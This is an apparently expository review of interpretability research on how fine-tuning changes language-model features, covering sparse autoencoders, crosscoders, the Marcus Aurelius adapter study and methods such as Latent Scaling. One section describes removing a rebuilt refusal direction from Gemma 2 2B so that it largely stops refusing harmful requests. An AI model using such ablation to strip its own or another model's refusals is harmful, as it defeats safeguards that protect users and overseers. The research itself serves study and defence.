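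Blackwell's later work interprets the same measure in the opposite way. In the experiments on three model sizes, Blackwell takes a high gap to mean that an adapter constructs new features and a low gap to mean that it reweights old ones. Fine-tuning on the *Meditations* gave peak gaps of 12.5, 29.3 and 77.1 in models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Blackwell now classes it as construction. The example of reweighting is a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a Stanford dataset of instructions and responses, which had the lowest gap of the four 70-billion-parameter models. This interpretation of the reconstruction gap is more natural, and it undercuts the earlier conclusion about Marcus.

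The split into 35% and 65% doesn't support that conclusion either, because a share of variance is different from a share of the change. Suppose the gap were 4 on every chunk without a dedicated feature and 5 on every chunk with one. Dedicated features would then explain 100% of the variance, even though most of the gap would be there without them. The 65% also includes everything the dedicated features fail to predict, such as noise, differences in vocabulary and changes in reconstruction error. To assign it to shared features, one would have to show that changes in those features predict the gap on chunks left out of the fit. Even fully explaining the gap would not explain the behaviour. At 70 billion parameters, a model that Blackwell fine-tuned on advertising copy had by far the largest gap of the four, 340.2, but the smallest change in output.

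Blackwell examined the shared features more directly, sorting 271 of them by the kind of text on which they were most active and counting how many weakened after fine-tuning.

| Features most active on | Share that became weaker |
|---|---|
| Archaic text | 70% |
| Both about equally | 64% |
| Modern text | 82% |

Features weakened more often than they strengthened in every row, and those for modern text weakened most often. Blackwell concludes from this that fine-tuning produces the archaic style by weakening nearly all features, especially those for modern prose, so that what remains sounds like Marcus.

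The table gives only limited support to this idea, which goes against the usual picture of training as adding something. It counts the direction of each change, not its size, so a feature that fell by 1% counts the same as one that vanished. The 271 may also include features that were active only in the base model, which would count as weakened by definition. Blackwell reports that such features existed, but the 271 and the 15 dedicated features make up all 286 active features at layer 22, which leaves no room for a separate base-only group. A general decline could also simply mean that the fine-tuned activations project less strongly onto the dictionary as a whole, so the difference between 70% and 82% is more interesting than the decline itself. To test whether the weakening has anything to do with style, one could weaken the same features by the same amounts in the base model and see whether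 it starts to write archaic English.

### Groups of features

The shared features were hard to interpret individually because the logit lens produced word fragments with no common theme. Blackwell and Holman therefore grouped them by co-activation, putting together features that tend to be active on the same chunks. They used k-means, an algorithm that divides items into a preset number of clusters, here five. At layer 16, it divided 211 shared features into clusters of 8 to 81.

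Some clusters were "tight circuits." The 11 features in one of them rose and fell almost together, and a single direction captured 86% of their variance. They were most active on chunks that stated core Stoic doctrine, such as the claim that virtue is the only good. Most features belonged to larger "loose coalitions," whose members varied more independently. The largest coalition was most active on passages about death and impermanence, and another on practical ethics and examples such as Cato. Layer 22 also had one tight cluster and several loose ones.

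K-means always returns the number of clusters it is told to find, so we need some measure of whether they are really there. The silhouette score is a common one. For each feature, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

averaged over all features. It approaches 1 for well-separated clusters and is about 0 when the boundaries could as easily run elsewhere. The Marcus clusters scored 0.098 at layer 16 and 0.119 at layer 22. A score of 0.1 means that the nearest other cluster is only about 11% further away than a feature's own. Blackwell acknowledges that this is low but argues that the clusters have coherent themes. The themes are weak support, though, since they come from reading the top passages in a corpus where nearly every passage is about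 virtue, death or the universe. A random set of features might get an equally convincing label.

The stronger argument comes from a causal test, in which Blackwell and Holman found that patching a whole cluster at once had a much larger effect than patching any single dedicated feature. The effect of the largest cluster at layer 16 peaked at 1.449, seven times the 0.207 for feature 9868. Blackwell concludes that "the right unit of analysis is the group".

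But the cluster has 81 features and feature 9868 is one feature. Dividing each peak by the number of features gives a rather different impression:

| Patched at layer 16 | Features | Peak effect | Peak effect per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster on death and impermanence | 81 | 1.449 | 0.018 |
| Cluster on practical ethics | 59 | 1.301 | 0.022 |
| Cluster on cosmology and governance | 52 | 0.563 | 0.011 |
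| Cluster described as inert | 8 | 0.191 | 0.024 |
| Feature 9868 | 1 | 0.207 | 0.207 |

Per feature, the cluster that Blackwell calls inert has a slightly larger effect than the most powerful cluster. Feature 9868 has more than eight times the effect of the average member of any cluster. These averages aren't measurements of single features, and peaks on different chunks don't strictly add. Still, the numbers are what one would expect if 81 features each contributed about 0.018, with no extra effect from acting together. Each would look inert by itself, as in the hundred-feature example of the previous section. That would still be a distributed change, but it wouldn't show that groups do more than the sum of their members, or that these clusters are better units than any other 81 features.

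The comparison may also mix the effects of fine-tuning with functions the base model already had. Setting a dedicated feature to zero returns it to its base-model value, but setting a shared feature to zero also removes whatever it did before fine-tuning. The article describes patching a cluster "in or out" without specifying the replacement value. If that value was zero, much of the 1.449 could be general damage from losing 81 working features, and the same operation might harm the base model as much.

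### Twelve advertising styles

Blackwell and Holman trained one adapter for the same base model on 1,200 synthetic pieces of advertising copy in twelve styles to see whether the pattern depended on Marcus Aurelius. The styles included legal boilerplate, old-money luxury, whimsical children's copy and Gen-Z social media ("bestie we need to talk about your jewelry situation").

The median gap on text outside the adapter's training data was 6.4 at layer 16 and 7.7 at layer 22. At layer 22, the gap for individual styles ranged from 5.3 for Hollywood glamour to 15.2 for the children's copy. Blackwell takes the gap as a measure of how far each style is from the base model's ordinary English. That fits the ranking, but repetition could also explain it. Children's copy full of rhymes and emoji is repetitive, so the fine-tuned model's own dictionary may reproduce it unusually well, which shrinks the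 denominator of the ratio and raises the gap.

At layer 22, 81 of the 664 active features were dedicated, or 12.2%, compared with 5.2% for Marcus. These 81 are unrelated to the 81 shared features in the Marcus cluster. The adapter seems to rely more on new features when it has to keep twelve styles apart. Another 254 features were active only in the base model, and both models used the remaining 329, so about half of the active features belonged to just one model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly shared features activate, unless many features are crossing the threshold between weakly active and off.

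The autoencoder again had very little training data, with 2,400 vectors (two per piece of copy) for 12,000 features. Blackwell describes this as "well within the range where feature specificity numbers are reliable" but reports no test of that claim. With five features per example, many features will be active on only a handful of chunks, and such a feature can easily appear in one model and miss the cutoff in the other. The 12.2% should therefore come with an estimate of how many features would look dedicated by chance.

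The shared features grouped more by register than by individual style. One cluster of 134 features covered warm, narrative copy such as Southern hospitality and dad jokes, and another of 107 covered formal or assertive copy, including luxury, legal and fitness advertising. Tech start-up manifestos were grouped with children's copy, apparently because both use short declarative sentences. These clusters were even less distinct than the Marcus adapter's, with silhouette scores of 0.061 for five clusters and 0.039 for twelve. The 81 dedicated features formed much more distinct clusters, with a score of 0.439. One cluster of eight features was active on all 100 pieces of children's copy and on only 13 other pieces.

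The dedicated features are therefore the ones with a clear organisation, which follows the styles that the adapter learned. The article doesn't report how patching them individually, or patching the children's-copy cluster, affects the output, but it does give effects for some other clusters. A tight cluster of 11 dedicated features, which Blackwell calls causally dead, had an average effect of −0.007 and a peak of 0.008. The cluster of 134 shared features, described as the workhorse, peaked at 0.65, but its average effect was only 0.006, about the same size as the dead cluster's. Positive and negative effects may cancel in that average, or the cluster may matter only on a few chunks. Either way, the replication supports the claim that features fall into recognisable groups better than it supports the claim that shared groups produce most of the adapter's effect.

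### Experiments that would settle it

The layer 22 result has some independent support. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo studied a LoRA adapter trained for mathematics with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, a model of similar size. They trained crosscoders on the base and fine-tuned models and identified the features specific to the fine-tuned one. In 100 paired ablations, removing those features had no detectable effect on the task beyond that of a random change of equal magnitude. The features did reappear across random seeds, which is mildly reassuring about feature 10347 but also shows that a feature can be reproducible without detectably driving the behaviour.

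Fujisawa and Kondo also ran baselines that the Marcus study lacks. When they gave a crosscoder the base model's activations on both sides, paired exactly, it found no side-specific features in any of 12 training runs. When the two sides came from the same base model but different halves of the data, it found 50 to 200 times as many as in the real comparison with the fine-tuned model. Any systematic difference between the two sets of activations can evidently produce "dedicated" features. Blackwell and Holman compared the two models on the same chunks, so this problem may not affect their results. Running the same checks on their dictionaries would still show how much of the fivefold gap, and how many of the 15 and 81 dedicated features, to attribute to fine-tuning.

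Testing the claim about reweighting requires the intervention used to measure $R(S)$, the share of the new behaviour that remains when only the features in $S$ keep their fine-tuned strengths. One would reset all 15 dedicated features to their base-model strengths, then only the shared features, then both groups together. If resetting the shared features removes most of the style and resetting the dedicated ones removes little, Blackwell and Holman are right about this adapter. If much of the style remains after resetting both, the change is in the reconstruction error rather than in either kind of feature.

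The clusters have not been compared with the sum of the 81 single-feature effects, or with the effects of many random groups of 81 shared features with similar total activity. A cluster that has a larger effect than both would be a real unit. In a related experiment, Blackwell plans to remove features from a cluster one at a time to find the smallest set that keeps the effect.

Blackwell has since run part of this programme on a different adapter, the 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Alpaca. Moving the features that the crosscoder had identified back towards their base-model values partially reversed the change in the model's outputs. Neither random sets of the same number of features nor noise of the same magnitude did so; in the talk version, *Fine Tuning Lora*, Blackwell describes the result of these controls as "nothing happened". This is better evidence for reweighting than anything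 in the Marcus study, because the experiment moves features back towards their base values and controls for the size of the set. The result would be more informative with a number in place of "partially", since reversals of 10% and 90% would have very different implications for where the rest of the change is.

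## How fine-tuning changes the strength of features the model already had

Blackwell and Holman inferred that fine-tuning reweights the shared features because the dedicated features couldn't account for the whole change. Other researchers have tested this idea directly, some with dictionaries trained on about a million times as much data.

If one dictionary, trained on the base model, serves both models, the earlier split of the difference vector simplifies to

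$$h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{base}} = \sum_i (z_i^{\text{tuned}} - z_i^{\text{base}})\, d_i + (\varepsilon_{\text{tuned}} - \varepsilon_{\text{base}}).$$

The sum runs over every feature in the dictionary, including those that were off in the base model. If the reweighting explanation is right, the sum accounts for most of the change, and the last term, the change in reconstruction error, is small.

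If fine-tuning changes the strength of features the model already had, the base model's dictionary should reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations almost as well as the base model's, and different features should be active on the same token in the two models. Both results are needed, because the first would also occur if fine-tuning had done nothing, and the second would also occur if the dictionary produced nonsense on unfamiliar activations. The reconstruction must also use about the usual number of features, because a dictionary of 65,536 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions can reproduce any new direction exactly if it can use enough of the old ones.

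The equation doesn't determine how many features change. Fine-tuning could strengthen a few old features a lot, as seems to happen with the persona features behind emergent misalignment, or shift ten thousand of them slightly. So evidence that the directions existed before fine-tuning doesn't show that the change is distributed across many of them.

### Whether the old dictionary still fits

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one autoencoder on a middle layer of Mistral-7B and another on the same layer of its chat version, then swapped them. The base autoencoder explained 68.1% of the variance in the base model's activations and 60.9% in the chat model's, while the chat autoencoder explained 69.2% in the chat model's. Replacing the chat model's activations with reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 0.10 with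 the base autoencoder and by 0.08 with the chat autoencoder. The base autoencoder used more features per token on the chat model (126) than on the base model (95), which suggests that its features fit the chat model slightly less well.

Blackwell's measure of the gap, the ratio of the two squared errors, is about 1.26 on the chat model (1,327 to 1,054), compared with about five for the Marcus Aurelius adapter. A small adapter is unlikely to have changed the model's features far more than full chat training did, so the gap is more likely smaller here because these dictionaries were trained on far more data, 800 million tokens.

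Unusual tokens can also inflate the gap. Kissane and colleagues left out the roughly 0.2% of tokens with extremely long activations, mostly the marker that opens a text and the first line breaks. Including them raised the base dictionary's error on the chat model from 1,327 to 724,350, so a gap measured without this filter could come almost entirely from these few tokens. Further training on only 5 million tokens from the chat model fixed the problem, bringing the base dictionary's explained variance to 65.4% with the outliers included.

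Transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually much. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also tested a version of that model fine-tuned on Python code. The variance explained by the base dictionary fell from 0.97 to −10.27, which means that the squared error of its reconstruction was about 11 times that of guessing the average activation every time. The activations of the base and fine-tuned models had an average cosine similarity of only 0.67. For a Mistral model fine-tuned on mathematics, the cosine similarity was 0.96 and the variance explained fell only from 0.68 to 0.58.

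The Gemma case also shows why the feature lists aren't enough evidence on their own. The share of the dictionary's features that were never active on the test text fell from 48% in the base model to 0.1% in the fine-tuned model. This happened because the dictionary had stopped working, but someone who looked only at the lists would think thousands of old features had come into use. The case is weaker as evidence against reweighting in general, because the Python training started from the chat model, where the dictionary had already failed to transfer.

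In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, using six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on an early, a middle and a late layer of each base model, using two billion tokens of ordinary text. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features, with 100 active on each token.

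Moving the base model from ordinary text to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about five percentage points. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added only two or three more. The total increase was 7–8 points, or about 9 relative to dictionaries trained on the chat models themselves. Most of the increase therefore came from the unfamiliar text rather than from fine-tuning. The Qwen models showed hardly any increase, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained on a lot of conversation.

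Two or three points may be a large share of the change, even though they are a small share of the whole activation. If two activations of equal length have a cosine of 0.96, the squared length of their difference is only 8% of either one's. A dictionary could therefore reproduce nearly all of the activation and still miss a good part of the change from fine-tuning.

### Whether different features are active

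Galichin and colleagues addressed this with two ratios, which they computed only on tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9. That was 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The explained ratio is

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(h_{\text{tuned}}, \hat h_{\text{tuned}})}{\text{MSE}(h_{\text{tuned}}, h_{\text{base}})},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $\hat h_{\text{tuned}}$ is the base dictionary's reconstruction. Below 1, the reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation is. The intersection ratio compares the sets of active features, $F$, in the two models:

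$$\text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{tuned}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{tuned}}|}.$$

The explained ratio was 0.3–0.7 and the intersection ratio was 0.1–0.5. With 100 active features in each model, the two models share about 18 at an intersection ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5. So on these tokens the old dictionary still works reasonably well, but with substantially different features active, as expected if fine-tuning reweights existing features.

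I think the second number is the more convincing of the two.

 The explained ratio depends heavily on which tokens go into it. At a cosine of 0.9, the squared difference between the models is already 20% of the activation's squared length, so a dictionary that always missed 10% would score 0.5 whether or not its errors had anything to do with fine-tuning. A more direct measure would be

$$\frac{\lVert \varepsilon_{\text{tuned}} - \varepsilon_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{base}} \rVert^2},$$

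in which any error that the dictionary makes on both models cancels. It compares the last term of the reweighting equation with the whole change.

Chopra found that activations in Gemma 3 1B stayed stable while feature strengths did not, and that this gap widened as training went on. At layer 22, between 400 and 2,000 training examples of inference between sentences, the cosine for activations fell from 0.971 to 0.960, while the cosine for feature strengths fell from 0.740 to 0.557. At layer 7, the cosine for feature strengths ended at 0.874. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so these figures describe a second round of fine-tuning, not the step from a pretrained model to an assistant.

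The learned threshold in Chopra's autoencoders is part of the explanation. Each feature has a score, $a_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, and is active only if that score exceeds its threshold $\tau_i$. If fine-tuning adds a vector $\delta$ to the activation $h$, every score moves by $w_i \cdot \delta$. Here $\delta$ is about 0.28 times as long as the activation and has a typical cosine of 0.03 with a random direction, so if $w_i$ has length 1, a typical score moves by about 0.8% of the activation's length. That is a small change, but the largest dictionary has 262,144 features. If one feature in 5,000 is that close to its threshold, about 50 could switch on or off, compared with the roughly 100 or fewer that are usually active on a token.

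Features near their thresholds are the weakest active ones, so they have little influence on a cosine. Threshold crossings therefore explain the large number of changed features better than the fall in cosine to 0.557. Feature splitting could explain more of the fall. Large dictionaries tend to divide a broad feature into several narrow ones with similar directions, and a small shift can move the activity from one to its neighbour. If $h_{\text{base}} = 10 d_1$ and $h_{\text{tuned}} = 10 d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ have a cosine of 0.96, then the activations also have a cosine of 0.96, but the lists of feature strengths have a cosine of 0 because they have no active feature in common.

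It is unclear how much of the result is an artefact of this kind. Chopra found the decline with all three sizes of dictionary, and it grew steadily with training, so fine-tuning clearly has some effect. But the description of what changed depended on the dictionary. Among the features that flipped at layer 22 after training on tool use, 42.5% were unrelated to any assistant skill in the smallest dictionary, compared with 12% in the largest. A useful control would be to add random vectors of the same length as the real difference vectors and measure how far the feature cosine falls. If it also falls to about 0.56, we can learn little about fine-tuning from that number.

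Training a second dictionary from a different random seed would also help. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders can reconstruct activations well after training on fairly little data, but need much more before their individual features become reproducible. So even when a dictionary transfers well, the particular features listed as reweighted might not appear again in a second one.

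### Rebuilding the refusal direction from old features

Chat models refuse harmful requests and base models mostly don't, so refusal is a good test of whether a new behaviour can be stored in features the model already had. Earlier work found that a single direction largely controls refusal. This direction is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild it in Gemma 2 2B using only the base model's dictionary.

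They ranked the features by how much more active they were on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, once in the chat model and once in the base model. They took the top 64 features from each ranking and found the non-negative combination that best fit the refusal direction. They then removed each rebuilt direction from the chat model's activations on harmful requests and added it to the activations on harmless ones.

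| | Features chosen from the chat model | Features chosen from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removal | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

All the responses to harmful requests were safe before any removal, and removing the true refusal direction also left about 10% of them safe. Only five features appeared in both sets of 64. Because the dictionary was trained without the chat model, this is fairly good evidence that chat training stored at least part of refusal by making existing features active in new circumstances.

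The cosine of 0.51 contributes less to that conclusion than it seems to. Suppose the dictionary contained 65,536 random directions. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, their cosines with the refusal direction would have a standard deviation of about 0.021, and the best 64 would average about 0.07. Add those 64 together. Their components along the refusal direction sum to $64 \times 0.07 \approx 4.5$, while the rest of each vector points somewhere unrelated, giving a combined length of about $\sqrt{64} = 8$. The cosine of the total is

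$$\frac{4.5}{\sqrt{4.5^2 + 8^2}} \approx 0.49.$$

So random directions would do about as well if picked for their alignment with the refusal direction. Galichin and colleagues picked features by their activity instead, but the two criteria are closely related here, because the refusal direction is a difference in average activation between harmful and harmless prompts.

The effect on behaviour is harder to explain this way. Removing a direction with a cosine of 0.51 takes out only $0.51^2 \approx 26\%$ of the component along the refusal direction, yet it stopped refusals as effectively as removing the whole component. The 64 features probably contain something besides their overlap with the refusal direction that matters for refusal. The right comparison for testing this would be random directions with the same cosine.

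The failure of the features chosen from the base model is less informative, because the target direction came from the chat model, which gave the features chosen from that model an advantage. The prompts also differed. The chat model received its usual chat formatting, while the base model received a plain instruction followed by a line break. Some of the features that training seems to have reweighted may simply respond to the format.

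### Dictionaries trained on the adapter

Prasanth K studied LoRA adapters for Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Alpaca instructions at ranks from 4 to 32, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The study trained new autoencoders on the difference vectors, instead of applying the base dictionary to the fine-tuned model, and compared the new feature directions with those in Gemma Scope, Google's published dictionaries for the base model. If fine-tuning reweights old features, many of the new directions should match old ones. But the best match for a new direction had an average cosine of 0.071, and at most 0.02% of the new directions had a match above 0.7.

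The paper compares the cosine similarity of 0.071 with an expected value of about zero, which is correct for a single pair of random directions. But it matches each new direction to the closest of 16,384 old ones, and in 3,584 dimensions the closest of that many random directions would have a cosine of about 0.067. The new dictionaries are therefore about as similar to the old ones as random dictionaries would be.

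This could mean that adapters write in directions the base model hardly uses. The average would also be the same if most of the dictionary's features never became active in training, because such features keep their random starting directions. Two dictionaries trained separately on the base model might also match poorly, and Prasanth K notes that the study lacks this baseline.

The other main result is that Gemma Scope reconstructs the difference vectors with an error larger than the vectors themselves at every layer and rank. Mayne and colleagues' work on steering vectors predicts this failure even if the model had every direction before fine-tuning, so encoding the two models' activations separately would be a fairer test. The adapters also left the model's outputs on test prompts unchanged, so the study can't connect their directions to any new behaviour, even if the directions are new.

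### Small shifts in most of the neurons

All of this evidence depends on a learned dictionary. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied neurons, which can be examined without one. They trained four models, from GPT-2 Medium to Llama 3.1 8B, on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely than the other.

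Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed direction $v_i$ to the activation, multiplied by the neuron's own strength $m_i$ on that token. The layer's output is

$$\sum_i m_i v_i,$$

which has the same form as a sum of dictionary features. After DPO, the directions $v_i$ had a cosine of 0.99 with their old values. The strengths changed slightly almost everywhere, so this is reweighting in a basis that nobody had to learn.

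DPO reduces toxicity only partly by weakening the few neurons whose directions promote swear words and insults, although an earlier explanation held that this was how it worked. Yang and colleagues tested that explanation by setting the 256 most toxic neurons in the original model to their average strengths after DPO, which produced only 2.5–24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Across the whole model, 52–58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity after training, and the rest contributed more. Most of these changes therefore cancel out, and the drop in toxicity is their net effect.

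DPO reduced the contribution to toxicity of more than half of the model's feed-forward neurons. The paper sorts these neurons into four groups, according to whether they point towards or away from toxicity and whether their strengths were positive or negative. Setting all four groups to their values after DPO matched or nearly matched the effect of training. In Llama, for example, the toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.278, compared with 0.241 for DPO itself. In two models the intervention reduced toxicity more than DPO did, as one would expect, because it left out the neurons whose contribution to toxicity rose.

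Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity without any training. They adjusted about 55% of Llama's neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction made the output less toxic. The toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as with DPO, but general text quality also declined somewhat. This is probably the clearest demonstration that many small changes can be enough to alter behaviour, although it doesn't prove that DPO relies on the same changes.

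A change involving so many neurons can still be simple. Subtracting a single toxicity direction near the end of the model achieved 50% to 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. As in the example of a hundred features in one direction, the change is spread across many neurons but fairly concentrated in activation space. A good dictionary might describe it with far fewer features than neurons.

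### Reuse, suppression and new mechanisms in reasoning models

Researchers have also found a lot of reuse when models are trained to reason step by step, although this training seems more likely to add something new. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* examined supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, which improves reasoning but damages general performance. Its crosscoders showed that training repurposed features shared by the base and fine-tuned models and suppressed features that only the base model uses.

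The study then blocked the training updates to one kind of feature at a time. The model didn't learn to reason when the shared features were blocked, but it still did when the base-only features were. Training did suppress those base-only features, but the new skill didn't depend on it. This result is a reason for caution about the Marcus Aurelius adapter, where Blackwell took the weakening of most shared features to be the source of the archaic style, because a widespread change in feature strengths may be a side effect of training.

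How much a fine-tuned model reuses from its base model seems to depend on how it was trained. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models, and tried to reproduce each reasoning model by adding two things to its base model: directions that each trigger one kind of reasoning step, and a classifier to select when to use each direction. This recovered about 76% of the performance gap between base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, but 11% when it was trained to imitate another model's reasoning. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation adds new ones.

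That result may be compatible with the finding that supervised fine-tuning repurposes shared features, because the two studies use different standards for reuse. A crosscoder can classify a feature as shared because both models represent it, even if adding its direction to the base model wouldn't produce the reasoning step. Fine-tuning could keep the feature and change what later layers do with it. The reweighting equation describes one layer at a time, so it wouldn't capture that part of the change.

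*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used sparse added features to approximate how fine-tuning had changed a reasoning model's feed-forward layers. It traced the model's tendency to hesitate to about 5,600 of these features, or 2.5% of the total. Removing them cut the length of responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. These features worked largely through computations that the base model already performed. Although they are a small fraction of the total, there are far too many to find by deleting features one at a time.

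## How features created by fine-tuning are identified and miscounted

A base-model dictionary can't list features that fine-tuning created, so most searches for them use a crosscoder, a method that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Searches using the original crosscoder design found thousands of features that seemed to exist only in the fine-tuned model. When Minder and colleagues checked one such list, they found about two thirds of the features in the base model as well.

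### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder takes both models' activations on the same token and computes a single strength for each feature:

$$z_j = \max\left(0,\; e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h_{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{tuned}} \cdot h_{\text{tuned}} + b_j\right).$$

It then rebuilds both activations from the same strengths, but with a separate direction for each model:

$$\hat h_{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h_{\text{tuned}} = b^{\text{tuned}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{tuned}}.$$

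If a feature helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned activation, training should shrink its base direction to almost nothing. The lengths of the two directions therefore indicate which model uses the feature. Minder and colleagues compare them with the ratio

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right),$$

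which is 0.5 when the lengths are equal and 1 when the base direction has vanished. They label a feature dedicated if its ratio is at least 0.9 and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. For example, a feature with length 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model has a ratio of ½(1 + 0.9) = 0.95, so it is dedicated. If its base length were 0.5, the ratio would be 0.75 and it would get neither label.

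Other researchers define dedicated features differently. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, divide a feature's length in one model by the sum of its lengths in both, and set the cut-off at 0.95. The first feature in the example scores 1.0/1.1 ≈ 0.91 on that scale, so it no longer counts as dedicated. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits new cut-offs for every run, so even two counts from the same paper can use different definitions.

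### How a shared feature gets the wrong label

The original crosscoder minimises

$$\lVert h_{\text{base}} - \hat h_{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h_{\text{tuned}} - \hat h_{\text{tuned}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert\right).$$

The last term is the usual L1 sparsity penalty, except that it also increases with the length of each direction. Minder and colleagues showed two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look dedicated.

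They call the first one "complete shrinkage." Taking one feature in isolation, suppose a model's activation has a component of length $c$ along it. If the crosscoder reconstructs that component with length $p$, the loss is $(c - p)^2 + \lambda p$. This is lowest at $p = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $c$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. Now let $\lambda = 0.6$, with a component of 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 in the base model. The penalty shortens each by 0.3, leaving 0.7 and 0. The ratio is then 1.0, whereas the true lengths would give 0.85. The base model still has the component, but it is now part of the reconstruction error.

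The other artefact, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. If both directions have length 1, a shared feature of strength $z$ adds a penalty of $\lambda z(1 + 1)$. A pair of features, one for each model, adds $\lambda z(1 + 0) + \lambda z(0 + 1)$ and reconstructs the activations equally well.

The split is most likely when the two models use a concept in partly different places. Suppose the concept is active in both models on 80 tokens, in only the fine-tuned model on 20 others, and in only the base model on 20 more. An accurate dictionary would have three features, but a dictionary with two, one for each model, achieves the same loss. The fine-tuned model's feature is then counted as dedicated, even though the concept is also active in the base model on 80 of that feature's 100 tokens.

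Minder and colleagues found 109 likely cases of decoupling in their own L1 crosscoder. In each case, a dedicated feature and a base-only feature had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. Decoupling might also explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the base and fine-tuned models, often with similar meanings. They reproduced this pattern with synthetic data in which two models drew on the same concepts but seldom used the same one at the same time.

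### Checking a feature against the base model

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly dedicated feature, with its strengths and its direction in the fine-tuned model, and finds the multiple of it that best fits some set of target vectors $y$:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta\, z_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} - y(x) \rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_x z_j(x)\; d_j^{\text{tuned}} \cdot y(x)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}} \rVert^2 \sum_x z_j(x)^2}.$$

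They compute this once with the base model's activations as the target and once with the fine-tuned model's, then divide the first result by the second to get $\nu_j$. This ratio is near 0 if the concept is absent from the base model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. In the simplest case, where a feature is either off or on at strength 1, $\beta_j$ is the size of the concept in the target multiplied by the share of the feature's active tokens on which the concept appears. The decoupled feature above would therefore have $\nu = 0.8$, and the shrunken one would have $\nu = 0.3$.

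Fitting a feature separately to the two models' reconstruction errors and to their reconstructions also shows why it was miscounted. After shrinkage, the missing component is in the base model's reconstruction error, so the error ratio is high. After decoupling, other features have already rebuilt the concept, so the reconstruction ratio is high. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as specific to the fine-tuned model if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

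They also replaced the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ tokens, the crosscoder keeps the $nk$ largest values of $z_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert)$ and sets all other strengths to zero. This rule doesn't penalize length, so nothing pushes a short base direction to zero. It also discourages splitting a shared concept, which the L1 penalty did not, because the split uses two of the limited nonzero strengths on a token where one would do.

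Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, a feature counts as false if its scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled dedicated | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled dedicated | BatchTopK: false |
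|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat then medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, further reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

Changing the sparsity rule alone reduced the count for Gemma from 3,176 to 134. About a thousand of the L1 features pass the test with a cutoff of 0.6, but only 13 pass when both ratios must be below 0.2.

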